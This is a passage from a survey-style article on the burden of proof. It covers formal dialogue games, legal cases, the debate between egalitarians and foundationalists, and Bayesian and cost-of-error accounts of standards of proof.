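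Lawyers can consult a statute or earlier decisions to find out which version is right. Paul and Olga, arguing about whether a car with an airbag is safe, may have no written rule to consult. They would have to give their own reasons for placing the burden on one side, and those reasons might be evenly matched. The metadialogue would then need a default, just as the original dispute did.

### Letting a judge allocate the burden

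When two players cannot agree about the burden of proof, a third party can decide. *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) describes a game with a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge. In the pleadings phase the parties argue, and after each party's turn the judge may exclude a move as illegal, allocate the burden of production on a disputed point, or end the phase. In the decision phase only the judge moves, to decide the case.

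If the judge says nothing, the challenge rule determines who has the burden of production. The judge can reverse the burden at once by ordering the challenger to prove the negation, or can wait to see whether the challenged party accepts the burden or replies "Why not?". If the party replies "Why not?", the judge must either exclude the reply or decide who has the burden, and nobody may dispute the decision.

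In Prakken's main example, the plaintiff claims that the defendant owes him 500 euros under a contract they both signed. She disputes her signature, and he asks why it should not be hers. The judge rules that a party who relies on a signature on an ordinary document must prove it is genuine. The plaintiff therefore compares it with three signatures known to be hers, and she produces another that looks different.

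The defendant then says that she was insane at the time, and produces what looks like a court document declaring her insane. The plaintiff disputes that it comes from a court. This time the judge puts the burden on the doubter, because the law presumes that a document that looks official is official. The plaintiff has a laboratory report that the document is a forgery, but the judge excludes the report because it arrived too late. The plaintiff then argues that he could not have known about her insanity, since she looked normal throughout the negotiations. The judge replies that he could have checked the court's register, and rejects his claim.

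This game can represent the allocation that Leenes found missing, because the plaintiff had to disprove something he had only questioned. It also deals with the other failures. If Ernie kept asking about trains, the judge could order him to prove that they are slow, or could end the pleadings. Ernie could not acquire a burden by flatly contradicting Bert, because a bare contradiction is not a permitted reply to a claim. Stubborn players cannot keep the game going forever, because the judge can end both phases.

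Here the judge's decision ends any dispute about who has the burden of proof, so no one has to be assigned a further burden for that dispute. In the ordinary-language version of the example, the judge cites a legal rule for each decision about the burden. In the formal version, the judge announces who has the burden without giving a reason. Prakken says that reasons could be added, but leaves them out for simplicity. The rules therefore allow the judge to choose between the two parties at random.

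### Making the burden something to prove

The adjudication game deals with the burden of production during the pleadings and takes the burdens of persuasion as settled before the decision phase begins. In *Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion* (2007), Prakken and Sartor let the parties argue about the burdens of persuasion too. Their logic can express the statement that a party has the burden of persuasion on a particular point, and anyone who relies on that statement may have to argue for it like any other.

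Suppose the defendant in the contract case has evidence of her insanity exactly as strong as the plaintiff's evidence that she was sane. The side with the burden of persuasion on her sanity must win outright, while the other side needs only a draw. In Prakken and Sartor's game, the players can claim either role. If the defendant claims the easier one, the plaintiff may reply that the burden is hers because she pleaded insanity. If he can justify this reply, a draw is not enough and she loses the point.

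The defendant may answer with an equally strong argument that the burden is the plaintiff's. He then loses if he has no reply, because in this game he must justify any allocation that would relieve him of the burden on his main claim. He can argue that his rule about burdens takes priority over hers. If she contests that, he can argue that she has the burden of persuasion on the question of priority. Prakken and Sartor observe that such debates can go on to any depth. Each debate still ends, because the logic assumes a finite stock of arguments and limits how often the players may repeat them.

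Prakken and Sartor test their logic on the case of an Italian, Mr L., who possessed some archaeological objects. Under a 1909 statute, such objects belong to the state if they were found after it came into force. Mr L. said that his were found earlier and that he had inherited them. Prosecutors charged him with archaeological theft. The criminal court acquitted him because "absolute uncertainty remained" about when the objects were found. It held that an accused person cannot have the burden of persuasion on a fact that might prevent his conviction.

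The state then sued Mr L. in the civil courts for the same objects, and won. In 2006 Italy's highest court decided that he had to prove they were found before 1909. The court reasoned that a private find before that date would be exceptional, and that the state could rely on what usually happens and on what the law treats as normal. Mr L. made the same claim in both cases, so the challenge rule would have treated him the same way both times. The courts treated him differently because of the presumption of innocence, which applied only in the criminal case, and the court's view about how such objects usually come into private hands.

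In *Schaffer*, the parents argued that putting the burden on school districts would make the districts spend more on their education plans. The Supreme Court replied that it would also increase the costs of litigation and administration, which Congress had repeatedly amended the statute to reduce. Prakken and Sartor represent this as a conflict between the value of a suitable education and the value of lower costs. They add a premise that lower costs matter more here, supported by the history of amendments. It then follows in the logic that the parents have the burden.

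If the premise ranked education above costs, the logic would work equally well, but the district's argument for that conclusion would fail and the Court's allocation of the burden would lose its support. The logic can derive who has the burden from the ranking of the two values, but it cannot determine which ranking is right.

Prakken and Sartor would not regard this as an objection. They claim only that their game draws the correct inferences from the information and the reasons about burdens that people put into it, not that it models how people argue in court. In his paper on adjudication, Prakken likewise says that the burden is ultimately for the judge to decide, so logical form alone cannot settle it. A formal model that determined the judge's decision would contradict this view of the law.

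A formal model can usefully represent an allocation of the burden of proof even when it does not justify that allocation. The *Schaffer* model shows that the parents' second argument depends on how one ranks education against costs. Prakken also hopes to use formal models to test whether procedures are fair and effective. In his own game, for instance, one can check that the judge answers every "Why not?" Checking that the answers are correct requires a standard from outside the game, such as a statute, the presumption of innocence or a view about what usually happens. A view about what usually happens might excuse Paul from proving that his car has wheels, though no statute does.

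## Whether some claims stand until someone argues against them

Most people would excuse Paul from proving that his car has wheels until Olga gives a reason to doubt it. Philosophers disagree about whether any claim deserves this protection. Michael Rescorla describes the two sides in *Shifting the Burden of Proof?* (2009). Egalitarians apply the challenge rule without exceptions, so a speaker must defend any asserted claim when someone challenges it. Foundationalists hold that some claims need no defence when someone challenges them without giving a reason.

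Rhode (2017) defines the protection in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*. Suppose Paul asserts P, and Olga asserts neither P nor its negation. P is privileged if Paul must support or withdraw it when, and only when, Olga gives support for not-P. Dialogical foundationalism says that some claims are privileged, and dialogical egalitarianism says that none are. The two views give the following results when Olga only asks "Why?"

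| Paul's claim | His duty under egalitarianism | His duty under foundationalism |
|---|---|---|
| "I have ten fingers" | Support it or withdraw it | None |
| "The sky is blue by day" | Support it or withdraw it | None |
| "My car is safe" | Support it or withdraw it | Support it or withdraw it |

The claim about fingers comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, whom Walton cites as making exceptions to the challenge rule. Even a foundationalist would require Paul to answer if Olga said she had seen him lose a finger to a lawnmower.

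The dispute matters to philosophers because critics have questioned whether intuitions and thought experiments are good evidence. Most philosophers still use them, although nobody has settled the question. They may do so under foundationalism if the claim that such evidence is good is itself privileged, but under egalitarianism they would have to answer the critics or stop using it.

### Eight kinds of basic claim

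Drawing on Rescorla, Rhode lists eight kinds of claim that might be privileged:

- reports of one's own feelings, such as "I feel happy";
- reports of what one perceives, such as "I see a ship";
- reports about one's own life, such as "I have never been to Tasmania";
- reports of one's immediate surroundings, such as "The armchair in front of me is burning";
- basic knowledge within a particular community, such as "The Earth is flat";
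- basic knowledge in all communities, such as "The sky is blue by day";
- basic conceptual truths, such as "All kangaroos are animals";
- basic truths of logic and mathematics, such as "1 − 1 = 0".

A claim does not have to be true to be on this list, as the flat earth example shows. The reasons for exempting the claims also differ. Asking Paul to prove that he feels happy is fairly pointless, because nobody else can check. He also knows best whether he has been to Tasmania, but he might be able to show Olga his old passports. His access to such evidence could be a reason to put the burden on him, as with the Dutch doctor.

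Rescorla does not think that these claims are exempt. He defends what he calls a "broadly egalitarian stance" on dialogue, but in *Epistemic and dialectical regress* (2009) he combines it with foundationalism about justified belief. On this view, Paul could be justified in believing that he has ten fingers without having an argument for it, and still owe Olga an argument if he asserts it and she asks for one.

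*Assertions Only?* (Bronner 2013) discusses one of Rescorla's examples, about the pianist Edward Steuermann. A man told Steuermann that he had written an essay to show why nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann replied that he did play it from memory. The man said, "You're lying." Rescorla finds the man ridiculous but suggests that he has a temporary advantage, because Steuermann must now justify his assertion to continue the argument.

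### Three arguments against egalitarianism

Rhode considers three arguments for exempting some claims and rejects them all. The argument from practical need starts from the law:

1. People often have to act before they have enough evidence.
2. To do so they need a default outcome, such as acquittal in a criminal trial.
3. A default outcome requires a presumption, such as innocence, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who questions it.
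4. Philosophical discussion resembles a trial in this respect.
5. Some claims in philosophical discussion are therefore privileged.

Rhode rejects premise 4, arguing that nothing of value outside universities depends on answering a philosophical question. This is too sweeping. Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, mentions disputes about the burden of proof in the ethics of organ markets and climate change, and people have to act on both subjects. Rhode's reply also does not affect the argument as it applies to courts.

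Premise 3 is more open to objection. A game that ends in a draw when the arguments are equally strong has a default outcome, but its players may still have to support every claim they make. The need to act shows that a procedure needs a default outcome, but it doesn't by itself justify exempting any claim from challenge.

A variant of the argument appeals to the need for knowledge. Scientists make progress partly by taking the main theses of their field for granted, and perhaps philosophers should too. Rhode answers that if people want philosophical knowledge for its own sake, it is unclear why they need it, and if they want it for some other purpose, the argument appeals to practical need again. But people who want knowledge for its own sake have a reason to argue in whatever way produces more of it, whether or not they need it.

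The argument from scepticism concerns the endless "Why?":

1. Egalitarianism requires people to support every claim they make.
2. Whatever they offer as support is another claim, which also needs support.
3. Nobody can complete an endless chain of support.
4. Nobody is therefore justified in believing anything.
5. This is unacceptable, so egalitarianism is false.

Rhode has three replies. First, egalitarianism requires support only for claims that someone challenges, so premise 1 is false. Second, premise 5 begs the question against the Pyrrhonians, ancient sceptics who accepted both egalitarianism and scepticism. Third, step 4 confuses what people can establish to someone else with what they may believe themselves. Paul may never satisfy Olga that he has ten fingers, but it doesn't follow that he should doubt it. The third reply is the strongest because it works even if Olga challenges everything,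 and Rescorla's separation of dialogue from belief also supports it.

Bronner attacks premise 2. Paul can hold up his hands, which gives Olga a reason to believe him without adding a claim for her to challenge. Likewise, Steuermann could play a piece from memory. Bronner admits that this clearly works only for claims that people can check with their senses, and that Olga could still ask why the hands are relevant. Most dialogue games would also need a new kind of move to allow it, because their players can answer a challenge only with statements.

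Foundationalists can also object, without appealing to belief, that egalitarianism makes it impossible to establish anything to someone who never stops asking for reasons. Rhode replies that egalitarians do not regard this as a problem, so the objection begs the question. Rescorla attributes it to the "unfortunate fact that there is simply no reasoning with some people". That attitude is reasonable if Paul can walk away without consequences, but less so in a game such as PPD0, where Ernie could win the dispute about trains by asking "Why?" until Bert had to retract his claim.

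The last argument appeals to the list of basic claims:

1. It is inappropriate to demand support for a claim such as "1 − 1 = 0" without giving a reason to doubt it.
2. Egalitarianism allows this demand and obliges the speaker to meet it.
3. Egalitarianism is therefore false.

According to Rhode, this begs the question because egalitarians deny premise 1. They would accept the burden of proof, and might defend the equation as a way of writing "One, less one, is none". Rhode objects just as much when egalitarians call their opponents dogmatic, since foundationalism openly allows dogmatism about basic claims.

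This charge of begging the question would apply to any valid argument against a view, since every such argument has a premise that a determined defender of the view will reject. Someone who believes that people must always keep their promises has to deny that you may miss a lunch appointment to take a stranger to hospital, but the example is still a good objection to the rule. A premise begs the question only if the sole reason to accept it is that one already accepts the conclusion. Plenty of people who have no theory about the burden of proof would find it odd to demand a proof that 1 − 1 = 0.

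Rhode objects to begging the question because it is a poor way to persuade an opponent. The argument from basic claims may fail to persuade a committed egalitarian, but it can give an undecided person a reason to reject egalitarianism.

Egalitarians have a better reply in the story of Steuermann. They can grant that a challenge is silly and still insist that a speaker who wants to continue the argument must answer it. The argument from basic claims then defeats egalitarianism if Olga's demand seems wrong because she has no right to an answer, but not if it is only tiresome, like asking the same question twice.

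### Whether the aim of persuasion settles the dispute

Rhode rejects the arguments on both sides, then asks which view better serves the purpose of philosophical discussion. To find out what that purpose is, he sampled 110 articles from 22 leading philosophy journals, taking the third article each journal published in every even-numbered year from 2006 to 2014. He classified the main dialogue in each article using seven types developed by Walton and colleagues. He counted 105 articles, about 95 per cent, as persuasion dialogues, in which each party tries to get an opponent to adopt its position. Three were inquiries and two were deliberations about what to do.

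Rhode classified the articles himself, then reclassified 22 of them with the same results. This shows that he was consistent, but not that other readers would agree. His categories also favour classifying articles as persuasion. He defines an inquiry as a collaborative attempt to prove or disprove a hypothesis conclusively, so an author who argues against other philosophers and claims only to have good reasons will probably count as persuading, even if the author wants to find the truth.

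Even if the finding is right, Rhode argues that when Olga questions P, Paul is more likely to persuade her by giving some support for P than by telling her that she is not entitled to ask for it. Rhode concludes that philosophers who want to persuade each other have no practical alternative to egalitarianism.

But this argument gives Paul only a tactical burden. A foundationalist could give him the same advice, because Paul need not support a privileged claim but may do so if it would help. Egalitarianism also requires Paul to withdraw P if he cannot support it, which is unlikely to persuade Olga that P is true. Paul may also want to persuade people other than Olga, and he might lose them if he defends an obvious claim at length against one doubter.

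Rhode does not think his conclusion applies to his own article, which he classifies as a deliberation because it gives advice on how to achieve a goal.

### Unequal burdens when the aim is truth

Another case for equal treatment applies when people argue to find the truth. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, argue that an unequal burden of proof is legitimate only when it serves the aim of a discussion, and that it seldom helps people find the truth. They think philosophers have generalised from courts and formal debates, which have other aims. For example, a New Zealand judge dismissed a charge against Chris Fowlie because the police search was unreasonable, even though it had found marijuana in his pocket. In a formal debate, an adjudicator cannot penalise a factual error unless the other team points it out.

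Safety can also justify an unequal burden. A handyman who borrows a ladder to clean a gutter may reasonably want evidence that it is safe before he climbs it. He doesn't need equally good evidence that it is unsafe before he refuses, because a fall is much worse than leaving the gutter uncleaned.

In 1983, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting evidence that linked a bacterium to stomach inflammation and ulcers. Most doctors blamed excess acid, and the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think doctors put too heavy a burden of proof on the new theory. But they accept that existing treatments were safe and reportedly healed about 95 per cent of patients within several weeks, while the proposed antibiotics had side effects. So doctors may have had a good reason to delay prescribing antibiotics, although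 this was not a reason to doubt that the bacterium caused ulcers.

In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) reply that a burden of proof can be a duty to possess evidence or a duty to provide it. They agree that both sides have an equal duty to possess evidence when truth is the only aim. Evidence that makes a claim more probable makes its negation less probable by the same amount, so neither side should have to meet a higher standard.

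The duty to provide evidence can be unequal even then. If someone remarks that dinosaurs are extinct, asking for evidence is normally a waste of time, but someone who denies it should explain why. Aijaz and colleagues think that, outside institutions like courts, such allocations are rules of thumb, like the rule that one should answer a question immediately. Such rules help people argue efficiently, which can help them find the truth.

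The disagreement is partly about words. Dare and Kingsbury say that supporters of an established theory have the same burden as everyone else but can meet it more easily, because other people have already gathered the evidence. Aijaz and colleagues would call this a lighter burden, because they count how easy a burden is to meet as part of its weight. They also suspect that Dare and Kingsbury mean only the duty to possess evidence, although Dare and Kingsbury define the burden as a requirement "to argue for or provide evidence for your position".

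Efficiency is a reason to exempt a claim from the burden of proof when the questioner already knows the evidence for it. A child who asks why people think dinosaurs are extinct does not know the evidence, and should get an answer even though she has no argument to the contrary.

Dare and Kingsbury themselves allow two cases in which an unequal burden helps to reveal the truth. The buyer of a used car has to find out what is wrong with it, although the seller knows the car better, because the seller has a motive to hide its faults. Taxpayers, by contrast, have to prove their income because they have the records. So even someone who cares only about truth must know something about the parties' motives and access to evidence before deciding who should prove what.

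Foundationalists may have more than one kind of claim in mind when they say that some claims stand until someone argues against them. Bodlović distinguishes cognitive presumptions, which people use to find out what is true, from practical presumptions, which help them decide what to do. "The Earth is globe-shaped" is a cognitive presumption because the evidence makes it the best candidate for the truth. "John is innocent" is a practical presumption in a criminal trial because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. It holds even if John is probably guilty. Bodlović adds that practical presumptions do not stop the regress of reasons.

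Bodlović also thinks that an opponent's burden depends on the kind of presumption. Someone who rejects a practical presumption has a burden of arguing, which means giving reasons adequate for the discussion. Someone who rejects a cognitive presumption has only a burden of reasoning, which an explanation can satisfy. He concludes that cognitive presumptions, strictly speaking, do not put the burden of proof on one side. If he is right, a person who denies that the Earth is round must give others some account of the denial, but foundationalists usually demand more.

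### A list of claims exempt from challenge

Walton stops the regress by adding to Hamblin's game a set of common-knowledge claims, which the players fix at the start and may not challenge. If "Trains can go fast" is in the set, Ernie cannot ask Bert to support it. If the set contains only a claim further down the chain of reasons, such as that people can usually tell when a train overtakes them, Ernie can keep asking "Why?" only until Bert reaches that claim.

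The moves permitted in a dialogue can depend on what counts as common knowledge as well as on the moves already made. In Prakken's notation, adding a common-knowledge set *K* changes the permitted moves after a dialogue *d* from *P*(*d*) to *P*(*d*, *K*). Suppose Bert has just said that trains can go fast. Ernie may ask "Why?" if *K* is empty, but not if *K* contains Bert's claim. Prakken's framework already allows for *K* as undisputed background knowledge, but someone still has to decide what goes into it.

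In Walton's version, a claim enters the set only if both players accept it. An egalitarian could accept this, because each player has agreed in advance not to challenge those claims. The set also limits challenges more than Hamblin's optional restriction, which a player can escape by withdrawing a commitment. But a stubborn player can defeat Walton's amendment before the game begins. If Ernie refuses to accept that trains can go fast, the claim stays out of the set and he can challenge it as often as he likes.

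Agreement does not make a claim true, either, and two people who believe the Earth is flat could add that claim to the set. If the rules still let them argue against it, the claim has the kind of privilege that foundationalists defend. If they don't, it has more protection than foundationalism gives any claim, because even good evidence cannot overturn it.

A referee could write the list instead, but would need a way to choose the claims. The old slogan that whoever asserts must prove does not provide one. Bodlović points out that people have used it to put the burden on whoever speaks first, whoever says something controversial, or whoever makes a positive claim. Only the first of these can be determined from the order of moves. A referee compiling a list of common knowledge has to judge which claims are controversial, as the Dutch Supreme Court did in the case of the yew trimmings.

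In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) doubts that any general rule will help philosophers. He argues that rules based on the form of a claim, on how strongly people believe it, or on the consequences of error all fail. Walton's players don't need such a rule because they agree on each claim separately, but this works only for claims that neither player wants to dispute.

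## How plausibility and the standard of proof decide who must argue

Paul seems excused from proving that his car has wheels because the claim is so much more plausible than the claim that his car can fly. Pairs like this suggest a general argument against placing the burden of proof by the order of moves. The following version is a reconstruction, and it makes explicit a thought behind objections such as Leenes's point about well-known facts:

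1. If a rule depends only on who speaks and what kind of move they make, it gives the same verdict when one claim replaces another throughout a dialogue.
2. People's judgements about who has the burden of proof can change when one claim replaces another in this way.
3. No such rule therefore matches people's judgements in every dialogue.

Let *d* be a dialogue about claim A, and let *d*′ be the same dialogue with B in place of A. If the rule *b* depends only on speakers and kinds of move, then *b*(*d*) = *b*(*d*′). If people place the burden on different players in *d* and *d*′, the rule's assignment differs from theirs in at least one of the two dialogues.

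The argument is clearest in a mixed dispute. Suppose Paul speaks first and says that the Earth is round, and Olga says that it is not. If the rule gives the burden of proof to the first speaker, Paul has it. He still has it if they swap claims and nothing else changes, so the rule makes him argue whether he asserts what everyone knows or denies it.

The first premise is true of the basic challenge rule, but some games are exceptions. In DC, a player can answer a challenge by pointing out that the challenger's own commitments already imply the claim, so the replacement must preserve the logical relations between statements. Walton's common-knowledge set is a more complete exception, because it exempts particular claims, such as "Trains can go fast", from challenge.

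The game in which Prakken and colleagues let players argue about who bears the burden of proof only partly avoids this problem. Paul might say that Olga should have to disprove his claim that the car has wheels, because every car on the road has them. If he claimed instead that the car can fly, he could say that Olga should have to disprove it because every car on the road can fly. The protocol treats the two reasons alike, so one of the players has to notice that the second is false and say so.

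The second premise is about what people judge, so experiments can test it. Bailenson and Rips (1997), in *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof*, wrote nine short arguments on topics such as abortion and baseball. In each, two speakers took turns making six statements in total. The speaker in favour began in one version and the speaker against began in the other, but the statements were the same. Readers said which speaker had "got more to do" to prove his or her case. They chose the first speaker 58 per cent of the time, although people who read the statements in isolation found the two speakers' statements about equally convincing.

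This result counts against the view that only plausibility matters, because the order changed while the claims stayed the same. The experiment gives weaker support to the second premise. Readers who found one side's claims more convincing tended to give that side less of the burden, but in the two-sided arguments the correlation was not statistically significant. However, the experiment dealt with contested issues such as abortion and did not include any claim as implausible as one about flying cars. *Reasoning Dialogues*, a review article in psychology, suggests that judgements of the burden depend on both the content of the claims and the structure of the conversation.

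Egalitarians can accept these judgements and still deny that the burden has moved. They would say that Paul must give an argument for either claim, but that for the wheels he only has to point at the car. Dare and Kingsbury take a similar view of established theories. But if Paul says nothing, a listener who already believes the claim about the wheels will still believe it, while one who doubts the claim about flying will remain unconvinced. If Paul can meet the burden for the wheels by saying nothing, it is odd to call it a burden.

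An egalitarian can answer that Paul loses the game if he stays silent, whatever the listener thinks, because he has broken a rule he agreed to. This answer is consistent and defends the challenge rule as a rule of play, but Paul's loss would still be no reason to doubt that the car has wheels.

### Plausibility at the start of an argument

Walton's *Burden of Proof* (1988) makes plausibility part of the burden from the beginning. He defines a burden of proof by how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other, so it includes a standard of proof and can be heavy or light. A claim that everyone in the discussion accepts may need no evidence, and when the arguments are balanced, a tiny amount of evidence can decide the matter.

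According to Walton, four things set the burden for a whole discussion: the claims each side has to prove, the rules (especially those about commitments), the initial plausibility of the claims, and any presumptions the situation requires. His examples of such presumptions are about safety. A doctor who cannot tell whether a patient's life is in danger should act as if it is, provided the downsides are acceptable. Someone who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded should treat it as loaded.

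When two claims start out about equally plausible, Walton suggests that the side with the more plausible claim at the end could win. If one claim starts far ahead, its defender has a much lighter burden under that rule. Walton's alternative comes from *The Great Debate*, a Canadian television programme. The audience voted before and after each debate, and the winner was the side that had gained votes. Walton calls this a Pierre Berton dispute. If the plausibility of the proponent's claim goes from *x* to *y*, and that of the respondent's claim from *u* to *z*, the proponent wins if

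*y* − *x* > *z* − *u*.

A side that loses plausibility scores zero, equal gains are a tie, and if neither side gains anything, neither has met its burden.

Walton thinks that this rule makes the burdens equal even when the starting points are not. It can also favour the implausible side. Suppose an audience gives "This car has wheels" a plausibility of 0.99, and a clever speaker raises the opposite claim from 0.01 to 0.03. The speaker wins with a gain of 0.02, because the defender could have gained at most 0.01, yet almost everyone still believes that the car has wheels. This may be a fair way to compare two debaters' skill, but a listener who wants to know about the car should look at the final plausibilities. Each claim has the same plausibility under either rule, so the choice between the rules has to depend on the purpose of the discussion.

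Godden and Walton explain that Nicholas Rescher distinguishes two burdens in *Dialectics* (1977). The side that begins by asserting a thesis has the burden of supporting it throughout. The burden of replying once the opponent has produced weighty enough evidence can move back and forth, and a presumption helps determine which side has it. Rescher calls plausibility the crucial determinant of presumption, whereas Whately denied that a presumption needs probability on its side. Among rival claims, the presumption favours the most plausible one until someone shows that another is more plausible. But Rescher also allows other grounds for presumption, since the parties to a formal disputation can negotiate their presumptions.

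Rescher's two burdens can conflict. If Paul opens by claiming that his car has wheels, he has the first burden because he spoke first. As Walton reads Rescher, the claim that the car has no wheels stands until Paul meets that burden. But Paul's claim is far more plausible, so by the plausibility test it has the presumption from the outset. The two views are consistent only if the plausibility of Paul's claim is enough to meet his first burden, and then the order of speaking no longer matters much.

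Calculating how much argument a claim needs requires a scale for plausibility. Walton's plausible reasoning does not use probability, the obvious choice, but treats a conclusion as no more plausible than its weakest premise. If an argument needs ten premises and each has a plausibility of 0.9, the conclusion also gets 0.9. If the premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten are true is only about 0.35. The two scales could therefore put the burden on different sides in a long argument. Dahlman, in *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?*, finds twelve meanings of the word in statements about legal evidence and argues that probability can capture them all.

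### How much argument a claim needs

Legal probabilists, who use probability theory to analyse trials, treat a standard of proof as a probability threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives more than 0.5 for the ordinary civil standard, about 0.75 to 0.8 for the intermediate American standard of clear and convincing evidence, and about 0.95 for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

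Bayes' theorem shows how much evidence a claim needs to reach such a threshold. A claim with probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Evidence changes the odds as follows:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To reach a standard *t*, a claim that starts at *p* needs a likelihood ratio of

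[*t*/(1 − *t*)] ÷ [*p*/(1 − *p*)].

Suppose the standard of proof is a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. A claim that starts at 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, so it passes without any argument. To bring it below the standard, an opponent needs evidence more than 2.25 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. A claim that starts at 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99, so its proponent needs evidence 396 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

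If the standard rises to 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, the claim that starts at 0.9 no longer passes, and its proponent needs a likelihood ratio of 19/9, or about 2.1. The burden of arguing returns to the proponent even though the claim is as plausible as before.

| Probability at the start | Ratio needed for a standard of 0.8 | Ratio needed for a standard of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None: the claim already passes | 2.1 |
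| 0.5 | 4 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 396 | 1,881 |

In a mixed dispute, both sides may need to argue. If the standard of proof is 0.8, a claim with a plausibility of 0.6 falls short, and so does its negation at 0.4. Raising the standard widens the range of plausibilities in which neither side meets it.

The murder trial of Sally Clark in England shows how the standard of proof affects a real case. She was accused of killing her two baby sons, who might instead have died of natural causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model of the case by Fenton and Neil, in which her probability of guilt starts at 0.0789. The evidence of bruising and the lack of any sign of disease raise it to 0.7019, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 27. That is enough to meet a standard of 0.5 but not one of 0.95, which would require a ratio of 222. New evidence that one of the boys had a disease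 then lowers the probability to 0.00459.

The calculation assumes that somebody wants the claim accepted and that the claim fails if it stays below the standard of proof. It can show that the prosecution's evidence is not yet enough, but the rule that the prosecution then loses comes from the law and is fixed beforehand. In Prakken and Sartor's terms, the calculation tracks the tactical burden, not the burden of persuasion.

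What the claim is compared with also matters. In the *Popi M* case, suppose the probability of a submarine was 0.01 and that of wear and tear was 0.001. The submarine would be ten times as probable as wear and tear, but its probability would still be far below 0.5, because most of the probability would belong to causes that nobody had argued for.

Some legal scholars reject thresholds altogether. *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* defends the relative plausibility theory, which says a court should decide which side's story makes more sense, based on features such as coherence and how much of the evidence it covers. This may better describe how judges and juries think, since few of them multiply odds. But this comparison alone gives the wrong answer in the *Popi M* case.

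### Deriving the standard from the costs of error

The choice between 0.8 and 0.95 need not be arbitrary if one knows how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *a* be the cost of accepting a false claim and *r* the cost of rejecting a true one. If the claim has probability *p*, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pr*. Accepting is better when

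(1 − *p*)*a* < *pr*, which is the same as *p* > *a*/(*a* + *r*).

If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the standard for conviction is 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, the standard is 0.5. The standard of 0.8 is right when a false acceptance is four times as bad as a false rejection, and the standard of 0.95 is right when it is 19 times as bad.

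According to Godden and Walton, Sidgwick thought in 1884 that the degree of proof an assertion needs depends on the likelihood of mistake, the likelihood of falsification, and the importance of the assertion. The first two affect how probable the assertion is, and the third affects what happens if it is wrong.

The formula also permits a second version of the argument from replacement. Suppose a handyman hears that his gutter is blocked and that his borrowed ladder is safe, and he gives each claim a probability of 0.9. Wrongly believing that the gutter is blocked would waste a climb, and wrongly ignoring a blockage would leave him with a wet wall. If he considers these mistakes equally bad, he can accept that the gutter is blocked without argument. A fall from the ladder could easily be 99 times as bad as leaving the gutter alone, so he should require a probability of 0.99 that the ladder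 is safe before he climbs. The ladder's owner therefore has to give him evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. Only the claim about the ladder needs support, even though both claims are equally plausible and the owner could have made them in the same words and order.

Plausibility alone therefore determines the burden of proof only when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The standard of proof is then 0.5, and whoever has the less plausible claim must argue. This threshold also minimises the expected number of mistakes. Dare and Kingsbury's equal treatment of both sides fits this case well, since neither side has to meet a higher standard than the other.

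The formula counts only the harm done by mistakes. A court might also care about the benefits of correct decisions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that fuller versions of the formula count them. A standard of 0.9 also doesn't guarantee nine mistaken acquittals for every mistaken conviction, because the actual ratio depends on how strong the evidence is in the cases that come to trial.

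The formula also seems to imply that different crimes need different standards, but Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that courts use the same standard for war crimes and petty theft. Convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are both worse when the charge is a war crime, and the formula depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. A single standard would be right if that ratio were about the same for every crime, which seems unlikely. A fixed standard does at least stop a court from lowering the standard for defendants it dislikes.

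### Whether every claim needs a burden

A threshold makes sense when someone has to choose, as a jury or a handyman does. In their 2007 paper, Hahn and Oaksford object that theorists have also applied thresholds to discussions where nobody has to choose anything and people may only want to become more or less confident of an answer. An argument that raises the probability of a claim from 0.01 to 0.2 has a likelihood ratio of about 25, which is strong, although the claim is still probably false. Asking whether the speaker has met the burden of proof would overlook how much the argument raised the claim's probability.

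Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, argue that a theory of argument needs a measure of strength more than it needs a rule about who must speak. They propose to use Bayesian probability, and they test the idea on arguments from ignorance. One example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't, and another is that a drug is not toxic because tests have found no toxic effects. The two arguments have the same form, but the second can be a good one.

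How much a clear test result shows depends on how well the test works. Suppose a test detects 95 per cent of toxic drugs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. A clear result is then 18 times as likely for a safe drug as for a toxic one. If the test detects only 10 per cent of toxic drugs, with the same rate of false alarms, a clear result is equally likely for both and so is no evidence either way. A dialogue game that records only "No toxic effects have been found" cannot distinguish these two cases. This supports the argument from replacement more firmly than judgements about burdens do, because the difference between the two tests can be calculated.

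Hahn and Oaksford see a theory of argument strength and a set of rules for discussion as complementary. They point out that if one side silences the other by force, nobody may ever hear the strongest argument.

Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, reply to the 2007 paper, which called extending burdens beyond the law a "hasty transference". They argue that trials and ordinary arguments both have local burdens and a global burden, and that the participants set the global burden, including its standard of proof, at the start.

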